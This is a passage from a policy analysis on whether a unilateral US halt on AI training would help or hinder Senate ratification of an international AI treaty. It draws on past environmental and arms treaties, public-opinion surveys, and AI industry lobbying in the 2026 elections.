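*DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, December 1986) reported that DuPont, which made 20 to 25 per cent of the world's CFCs, had changed its position that year and now supported worldwide production limits. The company cited new findings, including a drastic seasonal loss of ozone over the South Pole, and said that only cooperation among countries would be effective.

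DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, offers a commercial reason. Stricter American rules had come to look inevitable, and the companies preferred uniform limits everywhere to tighter ones that bound only them. Environmentalists had sued the EPA in 1984, and the settlement set deadlines for new rules. Maxwell (1997) also credits DuPont's economic interests, the threat of domestic regulation and the political impact of the ozone hole. The ozone hole may have persuaded DuPont's executives directly or by convincing them that Congress would act. DuPont would have behaved the same way in either case, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

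Writers disagree about whether DuPont already had substitutes for CFCs. Jehn (2026) says producers backed the phase-out only once they had found substitutes. DeSombre calls this a common mistake, because DuPont had stopped most of its research around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986. The company's remarks support DeSombre. In the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a DuPont spokeswoman said that alternatives were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. She also saw no need for treaty cuts, which suggests that DuPont had wanted a cap on growth and got a stricter treaty than it had sought.

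In 1987 DuPont had a good chance of being early with a substitute for CFCs. DeSombre notes that many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so a company would develop them only if customers had to buy them. A treaty covering the rich countries created many more of those customers than an American ban would have.

The EPA waited until governments had agreed on the protocol before proposing matching American rules, which would take effect in 1989. Its head, Lee Thomas, said that if the agency imposed the limits independently, some nations might decide they did not need to join, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Critics of the aerosol ban had raised the same worry about free riding. Thomas could use the prospect of domestic rules to influence American companies without giving foreign governments an existing American cut to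 exploit. A government whose AI halt took effect before any talks would give up that option.

The Montreal Protocol required countries to freeze production of the main CFCs, then cut it by 20 per cent by 1994 and a further 30 per cent by 1999. The Senate approved it by 83 to 0 on 14 March 1988, after two minutes of debate according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. Ten days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Reagan completed ratification on 5 April, but the protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it (Reagan Library, text of Reagan's statement, 1988).

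### Bringing in China and India

Members of the protocol could trade the controlled chemicals only with other members. DeSombre explains that this gave countries that bought CFCs an obvious reason to join, because joining secured their supply. The trade rule gave China and India no such reason, because they could make their own. Both stayed out until the members agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China then joined at once and India followed in 1992. By early 1999 rich countries had paid more than $847 million into the fund.

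Developing countries also had a grace period before any limit applied, and some used it to expand. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one factory making halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee eventually stopped paying for this. By 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons. An AI treaty that gave the lagging country a few extra years, plus compensation for stopping later, would also reward it for building quickly in the meantime.

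### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to an amendment phasing down HFCs too. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022), some Republicans asked President Trump to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did. In 2020, however, he signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which phased down HFCs at home.

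President Biden submitted the amendment to the Senate in 2021. One senator, explaining his support in the *Congressional Record* (2022), pointed out that Biden's EPA had found that the act and the amendment covered nearly identical lists of chemicals on the same schedule. The amendment would therefore change very little inside the United States, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted in *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (2022). Its main benefits were in foreign trade. The air-conditioning industry had forecast in 2018 that it would add 33,000 manufacturing jobs and $5 billion in exports by 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment, Joining 137 Nations*. Countries that stayed out would also lose the right to trade HFCs with members from 2033.

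The National Association of Manufacturers, the American Chemistry Council and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all supported the amendment, and Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* credits them with making Republican votes easier to win. No Republican opposed the amendment in committee. On 21 September 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 to 27, with four senators not voting. That was five votes more than it needed. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 343* shows 21 Republicans in favour and 27 against.

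Industry gave senators about as much reason to ratify this treaty as it could. American companies already bore the cost by law and expected to gain sales, and the main business lobbies supported ratification. More than half of the Republicans who voted still opposed it. Senators were also uneasy about China, which the protocol treats as a developing country with a later schedule. Before the final vote, they unanimously adopted an amendment calling for an end to that status.

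### The energy tax, Byrd–Hagel and Kyoto

Climate policy in the 1990s followed the opposite pattern. In February 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the heat content of fuels, known as the BTU (British thermal unit) tax. The House passed it that May by 219 to 213 as part of his budget. Manufacturers and energy companies campaigned against it, and the Senate replaced it with a fuel tax increase of 4.3 cents a gallon. American industry then had no general limit on its greenhouse gas emissions and good reason to think it could defeat one. In the calculation's terms, companies already had the outcome worth 1, and a treaty could only make them worse off.

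In 1995 governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate new emissions limits for industrialised countries but none for developing ones. Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel responded with a resolution stating that any such agreement must commit developing countries to specific limits in the same period and must not seriously harm the American economy (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). The resolution was not binding, but 65 senators sponsored it, and on 25 July 1997 the Senate adopted it by 95 to 0.

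The Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted that December, met neither condition. Its target for the United States was to cut emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level. Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

The Senate had unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, even though it also exempted developing countries for ten years. That exemption cost American companies less than Kyoto's would have. In 1987 developing countries made few CFCs, American producers could hope to lead the market in substitutes, and members could cut off trade with non-members. Under Kyoto, a steel or chemical company in China could have kept burning cheap coal while its American competitor paid more.

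Downie (2013), in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, adds that two-level accounts need to allow for changes over time in prolonged talks like these. The Senate approved the parent climate convention in 1992, when it required little of anyone. Five years later the same process was about to impose numerical limits on emissions, and companies that had taken little notice earlier had much more at stake.

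An AI treaty like the one MIRI proposes would satisfy Byrd and Hagel's first condition, because it would bind China and the United States to the same ceiling from the start. A prior halt would help the treaty meet the second, since American law would already have done most of the economic harm. But the halt would fail the first condition, because it would bind only the United States. A senator who applied the Byrd–Hagel test consistently would oppose the halt and then, if it passed anyway, support the treaty.

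### Chemical manufacturers against the hawks

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production and use of chemical weapons. It also requires ordinary chemical companies to declare certain activities and admit international inspectors, because the same plants can make pesticides or nerve agents. The Reagan administration began the negotiations and the Bush administration signed the convention in January 1993.

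Unlike DuPont, the chemical manufacturers supported a treaty without first facing a domestic halt. They had helped to develop the convention, and their associations repeatedly asked the Senate to approve it, as a senator noted in the Congressional Record. One reason was that the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters would have faced those restrictions if the United States had not joined. By April 1997 enough states had ratified the convention for it to enter into force on 29 April, with or without the United States.

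The treaty's opponents were mostly conservatives who cared about defence and sovereignty. Jesse Helms and his allies argued that key countries had not signed, that nobody could verify compliance and that inspectors would carry out unconstitutional searches of American companies. According to The Independent, their main objection was that members would have to share information. The Clinton administration had withdrawn the convention on the day of a planned vote in September 1996. The following April, Eagle Forum (1997), a conservative campaign group, warned that approval would serve as a prototype for other UN treaties.

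On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the convention by 74 to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted yes, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). Industry support was only one reason for the result. Clinton had also accepted the Senate's conditions and agreed to fold separate foreign policy agencies into the State Department, as Helms had long wanted. Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, endorsed the convention the day before the vote.

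The chemical companies could answer only some of the hawks' objections. A manufacturer that is willing to admit inspectors weakens the claim that inspections are an outrage against manufacturers, but it has no special knowledge of whether Iraq will cheat. Similarly, if halted AI companies told the Senate that they could live with inspectors in their data centres, that would probably influence senators, but senators would look elsewhere for evidence about hidden Chinese data centres.

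### Joining without the Senate

In November 2013 the United States joined the Minamata Convention, which restricts the mining, trade, use and emission of mercury, without a Senate vote. It signed and accepted the convention on the same day, and was the first country to complete the process, according to IISD (2013). The State Department said the United States could carry out its obligations "under existing legislative and regulatory authority" (UNEP, 2013). For instance, Congress had passed a ban on mercury exports in 2008. The National Law Review's *United States Ratifies Convention Restricting Use, Emissions, and Handling of Mercury* called the step highly unusual.

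A president could try the same argument if an AI halt were already law. If American law banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a treaty with the same ceiling would require the United States to do only what its law already required. If the argument held, the president could join the treaty without a Senate vote, which 34 senators could otherwise use to block it.

The argument covers only the parts of the treaty that match the statute. A law requiring American companies to stop training does not give Chinese inspectors the right to enter their buildings or an international council power over thresholds. A president could use this route for a thin agreement, with equal ceilings and each side relying on its own intelligence, but hardly for MIRI's full draft. Even the thin version would weaken if Congress repealed the halt. The United States would still be bound by the agreement to a ceiling that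 its own law no longer imposed, which is another form of involuntary defection.

The mercury convention also shows how this route can make a treaty rigid. The United States declared that any amendment to the convention's annexes would bind it only if it accepted that amendment. A ceiling on AI training would need frequent lowering as training became more efficient, and under a similar declaration each reduction would need a new American decision. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, two-thirds of the members can tighten the cuts on chemicals it already controls, and the change binds every member without another domestic vote. Members used this procedure to turn a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1999 into a complete phase-out by 1996.

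Congress could deal with some of these problems in the halt statute by authorising the president in advance to join an agreement that bound China to the same ceiling and allowed inspections. The decisive vote would then be the one on the halt, which would need 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67. Some senators would refuse to vote for a halt on those terms. Beijing might also put less trust in a promise that one president could drop, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement, which Obama had joined on his own authority, for a second time on 27 January 2026.

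### Which conditions carry over to AI

| Treaty | American rules beforehand | What companies could gain | Penalty for outsiders | Senate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1988 | Aerosol ban, with wider rules expected | A larger market for substitutes | No trade in CFCs with members | 83–0 |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | No comparable limits on ordinary producers | Continued access to foreign customers | Limits on trade in listed chemicals | 74–26 |
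| Kyoto, 1997 | None, after the energy tax failed | Little for most heavy industry | None | Never submitted |
| Kigali, 2022 | Nearly identical phase-down in statute | Exports of new refrigerants and equipment | No trade in HFCs with members from 2033 | 69–27 |

The CFC case matches AI least well on substitutes. DuPont could replace CFCs with a more expensive product, whereas a training halt would leave AI companies with the models they already had and nothing to replace the next generation. CFCs also brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's revenue, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides their models.

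A treaty could still protect the value of those models. Under a lone halt, Chinese competitors might overtake these companies within a year and take their customers, whereas a treaty would keep everyone near the current level. The company with the best model would gain the most from such a freeze. But its investors paid for growth, and a frozen market would be worth much less to them than a fast-growing one. In the earlier calculation, *v* would probably be well below 0.9, and the company would need a treaty to be much more likely than repeal before it put most of its money behind a treaty.

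Frontier AI resembles the CFC industry in having few producers. A few companies can agree on a position quickly, and DuPont's change of mind mattered because DuPont made so much of the world's CFC supply. But concentration also makes a repeal campaign easier to organise. It affects how quickly and loudly an industry acts, but it is weak evidence of which side the industry will take.

Trade penalties would be hard to use against China because it makes the product itself, which is also why they failed on China in 1987. The best American source of pressure is advanced chips, but Washington already restricts their sale to China, so threatening to cut them off would add less pressure than it would have a few years ago. The United States could instead offer to relax the restrictions if China accepted the treaty, much as the ozone fund paid developing countries to join. Supplying chips would be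 far more contentious than supplying factory equipment, because a government that later left the treaty could use them to train models.

The table also suggests that rules already in force at home help a treaty pass, but the reason may instead be that restrictions that cost industry little tend to become law and then treaties. Congress passed the AIM Act partly because manufacturers were already willing to move away from HFCs, and it dropped the energy tax because industry opposed it. A halt on AI training would be an expensive restriction that became law over the objections of the companies it bound, perhaps after an accident. None of the four treaties followed a domestic rule like that. DeSombre warned against drawing lessons from Montreal too freely, partly because CFCs are a limited set of industrial chemicals and the countries most worried about them also made most of them. The second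 condition would also hold for an American halt, at least at first. It is less clear that the first would, since general-purpose AI has many more uses than CFCs had.

### Companies that chose repeal

American state energy laws show how a determined industry can fight a costly rule. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied laws that required electricity companies to buy renewable power. She found that the companies and their allies often misjudged a law's effects when it passed, an uncertainty she calls the "fog of enactment". Once they understood what the law would cost them, they lobbied, spent campaign money and tried to sway public opinion to get it weakened or repealed.

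Ohio passed its law almost unanimously in 2008. Electricity companies pushed for changes, and in 2014 the legislature froze the requirements for two years. In 2019 it cut them sharply and made customers pay to rescue two nuclear plants. FirstEnergy, whose subsidiary had owned the plants, later admitted bribing officials to help pass the 2019 law. Kansas made its renewable requirement voluntary in 2015, six years after adopting it.

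These companies had no reason to form DeSombre's coalition. An electricity company in Ohio does not compete with one in Shanghai, so a treaty that forced Chinese companies to buy wind power would not have helped it, and its only available relief was repeal. AI companies do compete with Chinese ones, so their position is closer to DuPont's. But the CFC Alliance also had foreign competitors, and it spent its first six years opposing regulation, then turned to a treaty when further American rules looked unavoidable.

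That makes the durability of a halt important to the companies as well as to senators. Executives who expected the next Congress to lift the halt would work for that, but if they thought it would last, lobbying for a treaty would be a better use of their money. A treaty might also appeal to a president who was tired of defending the halt. *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Dietz, Marchiori and Tavoni, 2012) finds, in a formal model, that a powerful business lobby can increase a government's incentive to sign, because signing strengthens the government's position when it later bargains with the lobby over emissions. Senators who sympathised with the companies could also see that a treaty would strengthen the president's position, and might vote no to keep repeal possible.

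Timing favours repeal. Ohio's electricity companies took six years to win a freeze, partly because the law's costs arrived gradually. AI companies would know the cost of a halt on the first day, so they could start lobbying for repeal that week, while a treaty would take months or years to negotiate. Until a text existed, *t* would be close to zero, and even a company that preferred a treaty to a long fight over repeal would have nothing to ask the Senate to approve.

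## Surveys and experiments on public support for going first

Senators voting on an AI treaty would have to think about voters as well as companies. Researchers do not seem to have tested how Americans would feel about a treaty after the US had already stopped AI development. But they have studied whether people want their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions when other countries do not, and how people judge a president who makes a military concession to China without getting anything in return. Americans are quite tolerant of acting alone on climate but much less tolerant of one-sided concessions to China, so their reaction to an AI halt would depend a good deal on which of the two they thought it resembled.

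### Climate action when others do nothing

Many scholars of international relations have argued that countries can sustain cooperation through tit for tat, in which each one cuts emissions only as long as the others do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, tested whether citizens want their governments to behave this way. They began with existing polls. In 2009 the German Marshall Fund interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 13 countries. It asked Americans whether their country should do "as much as it can" against climate change even if others did less, or "only as much as other countries do," and asked Europeans the same about European countries. On average 79 per cent chose to do as much as possible. The lowest share was 61 per cent, in Turkey.

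Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, the World Bank asked people in 16 countries whether their country should limit its emissions if the others reached an agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they did not. About 86 per cent said yes to both questions, 8 per cent only to the first, and about 3 per cent only to the second. The word "responsibility" may have encouraged people to say yes, but the Marshall Fund presented its two options neutrally and found nearly as much support for acting regardless of what other countries did.

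Unlike those two surveys, nine surveys of Americans that Anthony Leiserowitz and his colleagues ran between 2002 and 2013 named particular countries. Respondents could say that the United States should cut emissions whatever others did, only if industrial countries such as Germany and Japan did, only if developing countries such as China and India did too, or not at all.

| American respondents | Number | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Do not act |
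| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Marshall Fund, 2009 | 888 | 76% | 24% | Not offered |
| World Bank, 2009 | 1,079 | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Leiserowitz and colleagues, average of nine surveys | 673 to 2,164 each | 80% | 13% | 7% |

In the last row, 13 per cent wanted others to act, including 9 per cent who insisted that China and India do so. People who would act only if others did, like the both-or-neither senators in the invented Senate, are a small minority in these surveys.

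Tingley and Tomz then ran their own survey of 708 Americans. They asked what the United States should do if most other countries increased their use of fossil fuels by a lot or a little, kept it the same, or reduced it by a little or a lot. They scored each answer from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts, and over 70 when they made large ones. The average didn't fall when other countries burned more, and about as many people wanted to make up for the foreign increase as wanted to copy it.

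The volunteers came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 53 per cent were Democrats and 25 per cent were Republicans. That skew raises the average score, but it may matter less for estimating how many people follow other countries, since about 28 per cent of the Republicans consistently did so, compared with 21 per cent of the Democrats. Each person also answered all five versions of the question, so some may have repeated an answer to seem consistent.

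### The case that other countries matter

*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) surveyed 2,000 adults in each of France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax in April 2019. Each person saw only one version of the policy. Half read that their own country had decided to introduce the tax, and half read that their country and other major economies had decided to introduce it. Support was 53 per cent for the lone tax and 59 per cent for the joint one. The researchers could not rule out that true support for the lone tax was only 50 per cent.

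They also told some respondents how well experts expected the tax to work. Among people who read that it would prevent most of the damage from climate change, 57 per cent backed a lone tax and 62 per cent a joint one. Among people who read that it would prevent only a little of the damage, support was almost the same whether or not other countries joined. The researchers suspected that joint action is popular partly because people expect it to work better, but the results from these two groups conflicted on that point.

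The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Even in the Mechanical Turk survey, 22 per cent of people wanted the United States to do more when other countries went from no change to small cuts, and only 3 per cent wanted it to do less. Most people's opinions do not depend on what other countries do, but the minority whose opinions do can decide a close vote. A rise from 53 to 59 per cent turns a doubtful majority into a fairly safe one, though still well short of two-thirds.

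Arguments about free riding can reduce support for going first. Inside Science, a science news service, described an experiment in which researchers told some Americans that their country produces only a fifth of carbon emissions and could not solve the problem alone. Support for acting alone fell from 72 to 60 per cent. In a similar test in India, it fell only from 60 to 58 per cent. Beiser-McGrath (2017) reviewed such research in *How strong is public support for unilateral climate policy* and concluded that support drops somewhat when people hear about costs and free riding but remains quite high. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019) reports an experiment in which people who learned that other countries were not cutting their emissions still supported the way international agreements are designed.

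These figures probably overstate support for a unilateral AI halt, because a country that cuts emissions alone does not risk losing a technological lead to a rival. The free-riding argument lowered American support for climate action by 12 points, and the argument that China would win an AI race is more frightening.

### Whether voters would back a threat to restart

A reciprocity clause, which would end the halt if China refused to stop, works as a threat only if Americans would go back to training. Climate surveys give some reason to doubt that they would. Tingley and Tomz described a foreign country that had said five years earlier that it would cut its use of fossil fuels, but had since increased it sharply. Only 3 per cent of respondents thought the United States should respond by burning more itself. Many preferred other punishments, with 48 per cent wanting to criticise the country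 publicly and 37 per cent wanting to cut off trade with it.

Half of the respondents were told that the country had signed a treaty promising the cuts. In that group, support for cutting off trade was 14 points higher, at 51 per cent, and support for public criticism was 11 points higher, at 59 per cent, but support for burning more was no higher. If opinion on AI were similar, voters would be more willing to punish China by cutting off trade than by restarting American training, and most willing after China had signed a treaty. Supporters of a halt could take that as a reason to seek a treaty quickly. But Chinese diplomats can read the same polls and might discount the threat to restart, which could make things harder for American negotiators.

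But the parallel may fail here. Burning more coal because another country cheated harms the people who burn it and gives their country no advantage over the cheater. Restarting AI training would at least prevent a rival from pulling ahead, so more voters might accept it.

A conditional halt may also impress foreigners less. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries on responses to other governments' pledges. Only unconditional pledges increased public support abroad for ambitious policy. A government that made its pledge conditional on receiving money or technology gained foreign support for those transfers only if it also made an ambitious unconditional pledge. An American president who wanted to influence opinion in Europe or India might therefore do better with an unconditional halt, even though a reciprocity clause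 would make the halt easier to pass at home. In China, where the public does not vote on treaties, the difference would matter only as far as leaders care what people think. *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy*, a survey experiment there, found strong support for acting on climate without waiting for others, despite years in which governments had insisted on reciprocity. But this is weak evidence about Chinese opinion on AI, a technology on which China is trying to catch up.

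### Hawks and doves

The climate surveys did not take into account which president was acting. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to test the saying that only Nixon could go to China. They found that hawkish leaders face less domestic resistance than dovish ones when they try to make peace with an enemy.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) had already described the main experiment for general readers. In April and May 2017 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about a fictional President Richards in 2027. They randomly varied his party, Democratic or Republican, and his reputation as a hawk or a dove. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flashpoint. Half of the respondents read that Richards had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had left things as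 they were.

Compared with doing nothing, ordering the withdrawal raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, they punished both presidents, the dove significantly more. If China responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the hawk's advantage. Voters were more confident that a conciliatory policy served the national interest when a hawk adopted it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate. The argument about the ratification premium concerned what a dovish president must give senators, but he may also lose support among voters. If he halted American AI, he might lose so much approval that he had less influence over senators when a treaty arrived, even if the halt had persuaded China to negotiate.

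An AI halt could be more popular than a military withdrawal. Taking troops out of the Arctic offers voters almost nothing, while a halt might protect them from a danger they already fear. People who had just lived through an AI disaster might see the president as acting for them and hardly think about Beijing. The experiment also measured approval of the president, not support for a treaty. A voter could dislike the first concession and still want China to sign something afterwards, perhaps even more strongly. A hawkish president might be at a disadvantage abroad if Chinese leaders found it harder to believe the gesture was sincere.

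### What pollsters have asked about AI

To be useful on this question, an AI survey would have to ask separately about support for an American pause, a treaty, and a pause only if China agrees. No poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Without one, supporters of a halt can cite general worry about AI and opponents can cite general worry about China, but neither measures which concern people would put first.

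Even if one poll asked about a lone pause and another about a treaty, their results would not show how many people support both. If 55 per cent supported a lone pause and 65 per cent supported a treaty, the share who supported both could be anything from 20 to 55 per cent. At 20 per cent, most supporters of the pause would oppose the treaty, as the go-it-alone senators do when the halt looks permanent.

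A survey modeled on the question Leiserowitz and his colleagues asked about emissions might ask whether the United States should stop training more powerful models whatever other countries do, only if its allies stop, only if China stops as well, or not at all. A pollster could also tell a random half of the sample that American companies had already stopped under a law passed last year while Chinese companies had not, and then ask everyone whether the Senate should approve the same treaty. The difference between the two halves would show whether a halt makes voters more likely to support ratification. The poll's sponsor would matter too, since AI companies and groups campaigning for a pause both have reasons to prefer particular wording.

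The figure most likely to appear in this debate comes from an exit poll for NBC News during the congressional elections of November 2026. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the same total but describes the subject as "AI and data centers." CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. These descriptions leave it unclear whether voters were judging AI or only the buildings that house it.

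Opposition to data centres is mostly local. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their own communities, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Someone who objects to noise or water use might be satisfied if the data centre went to another state. An AI treaty like MIRI's might not satisfy that person, because its monitored facilities would also have neighbours.

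The exit poll also measured how important the issue was to voters, which is different from what they wanted done about it. Most voters think AI does more harm than good, as CBS News reported, but some may want safety rules, others may want protection for jobs, and others may oppose any agreement that admits Chinese inspectors. Nazzaro and Frazin put the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ahead of AI in importance to voters. In a pre-election poll of Wisconsin voters, described in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, although opposition to them was strong.

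### Costs, campaigns and the Senate

Support for climate policy falls when people see a price. Bechtel and colleagues showed people in the United States and the same three European countries pairs of climate plans with randomly chosen features and asked which they preferred. The lowest cost shown to Americans was $53 a month per household. Across the four countries, support was 6 points lower for plans at roughly twice the lowest cost and 17 points lower at four times. Tingley and Tomz had earlier found that World Bank respondents who expected energy prices to rise were just as willing to act alone as those who did not. But those respondents only vaguely expected higher prices, while Bechtel and colleagues gave specific amounts. A pollster who asks about an AI pause without mentioning jobs, pensions invested in technology shares or products that stop improving will learn how people felt before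 they knew what they could lose.

No campaign has yet tried to change these opinions. After a halt, the companies would have strong reasons to run one, and people who dislike the industry might not discount its arguments. *How interest groups influence public opinion* describes experiments on an EU–US trade agreement and the Paris climate agreement. In the trade experiment, knowing which organisation made an argument had almost no effect on opinion, whether the argument was strong or weak. If the same is true of AI, a halted company's warning about China might persuade people as much as a retired general's would.

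Even firm national majorities may not move senators. No senator voted against the Byrd–Hagel resolution, but in the surveys that Leiserowitz and his colleagues began five years later, only about 9 per cent of Americans wanted to wait for developing countries. Republican voters and senators also differed sharply on the test ban treaty in 1999. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups might block what voters want, or that leaders might delay in order to win concessions abroad. Voters may also give pollsters an opinion but choose senators for other reasons. That would fit Wisconsin voters, who strongly opposed data centres but cared more about the cost of living.

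The Senate's two-thirds rule makes national figures even less informative. Senators from 17 states can block a treaty, so one with 65 per cent support nationally might still be defeated if opposition were concentrated in enough states. A president counting votes would learn more from a poll in the states of undecided senators, with a question that described the costs of the halt and the main objections to the treaty. The poll would also need to ask whether people would vote against a senator who disagreed with them about the treaty.

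## What AI companies have lobbied and spent for

Voters who rank AI below the cost of living can still hear a lot about it through political advertisements. In the 2026 congressional elections, two rival donor networks paid for these on a scale the AI industry had never tried before. One network wanted light regulation and the other wanted stronger safeguards, and both drew largely on technology money. None of the companies involved was under a halt, so the spending shows what they want while they are free to train new models. It is only indirect evidence of what they would want from a treaty after a halt.

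### Two networks of donors

Both networks worked through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network wants a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. It opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). A halt would be the clearest example of such a delay. The network's leaders say light regulation is crucial in the race against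 China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The network's stated aim was to build "enduring infrastructure" (SiliconANGLE, 2025, quoting its website), and it finished the 2026 elections with just over $20 million in hand. Opponents of an AI halt therefore already have an organisation with staff and money, whereas the business groups that Pierson and Patashnik describe had to organise after a law hurt them.

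Public First Action, a nonprofit with super PACs for each party, formed to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with the Republican Chris Stewart. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that the group wants more openness from AI companies, regulation of the most serious risks and controls on chip exports, and that it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard. The group said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that none of it be used to influence elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

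The two sides disagree less than their advertisements imply. Both support some safeguards, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and Carson accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state ones. Their dispute was over who should write American rules and how strict those rules should be, not over a halt or a treaty.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the fullest post-election count of the spending, though its total for Public First comes from the group itself.

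| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The total in federal filings is lower, partly because they leave out state races such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarises a CNBC analysis of filings up to 20 October, which found that the two camps together spent about $78.5 million on federal candidates. About 74 per cent of it went to primaries.

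### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight between the networks was a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking him when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the vote in June, outside groups of all kinds had spent more than $40 million on the race. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39 per cent to 35.

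Lasher's win was hardly a victory for light regulation, since he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that forecasts had favoured Lasher and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in his support. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin thought the backlash had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. He had an obvious interest in that account, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

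The spending may have mattered more as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this kind of money is partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry will become a target. A senator considering sponsoring a halt would notice. But OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again.

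Leading the Future's reasons for targeting Bores are more useful for predicting how the industry would treat a halt. New York's governor had persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it, and neither version came close to stopping a training run. CNBC reports that the network supported the weakened law but spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger one.

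### Why high win rates prove little

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, or 85 per cent. A group that gave money to 40 candidates who each had a 95 per cent chance of winning, and to eight who each had an even chance, would expect 38 + 4 = 42 winners even if its money had no effect.

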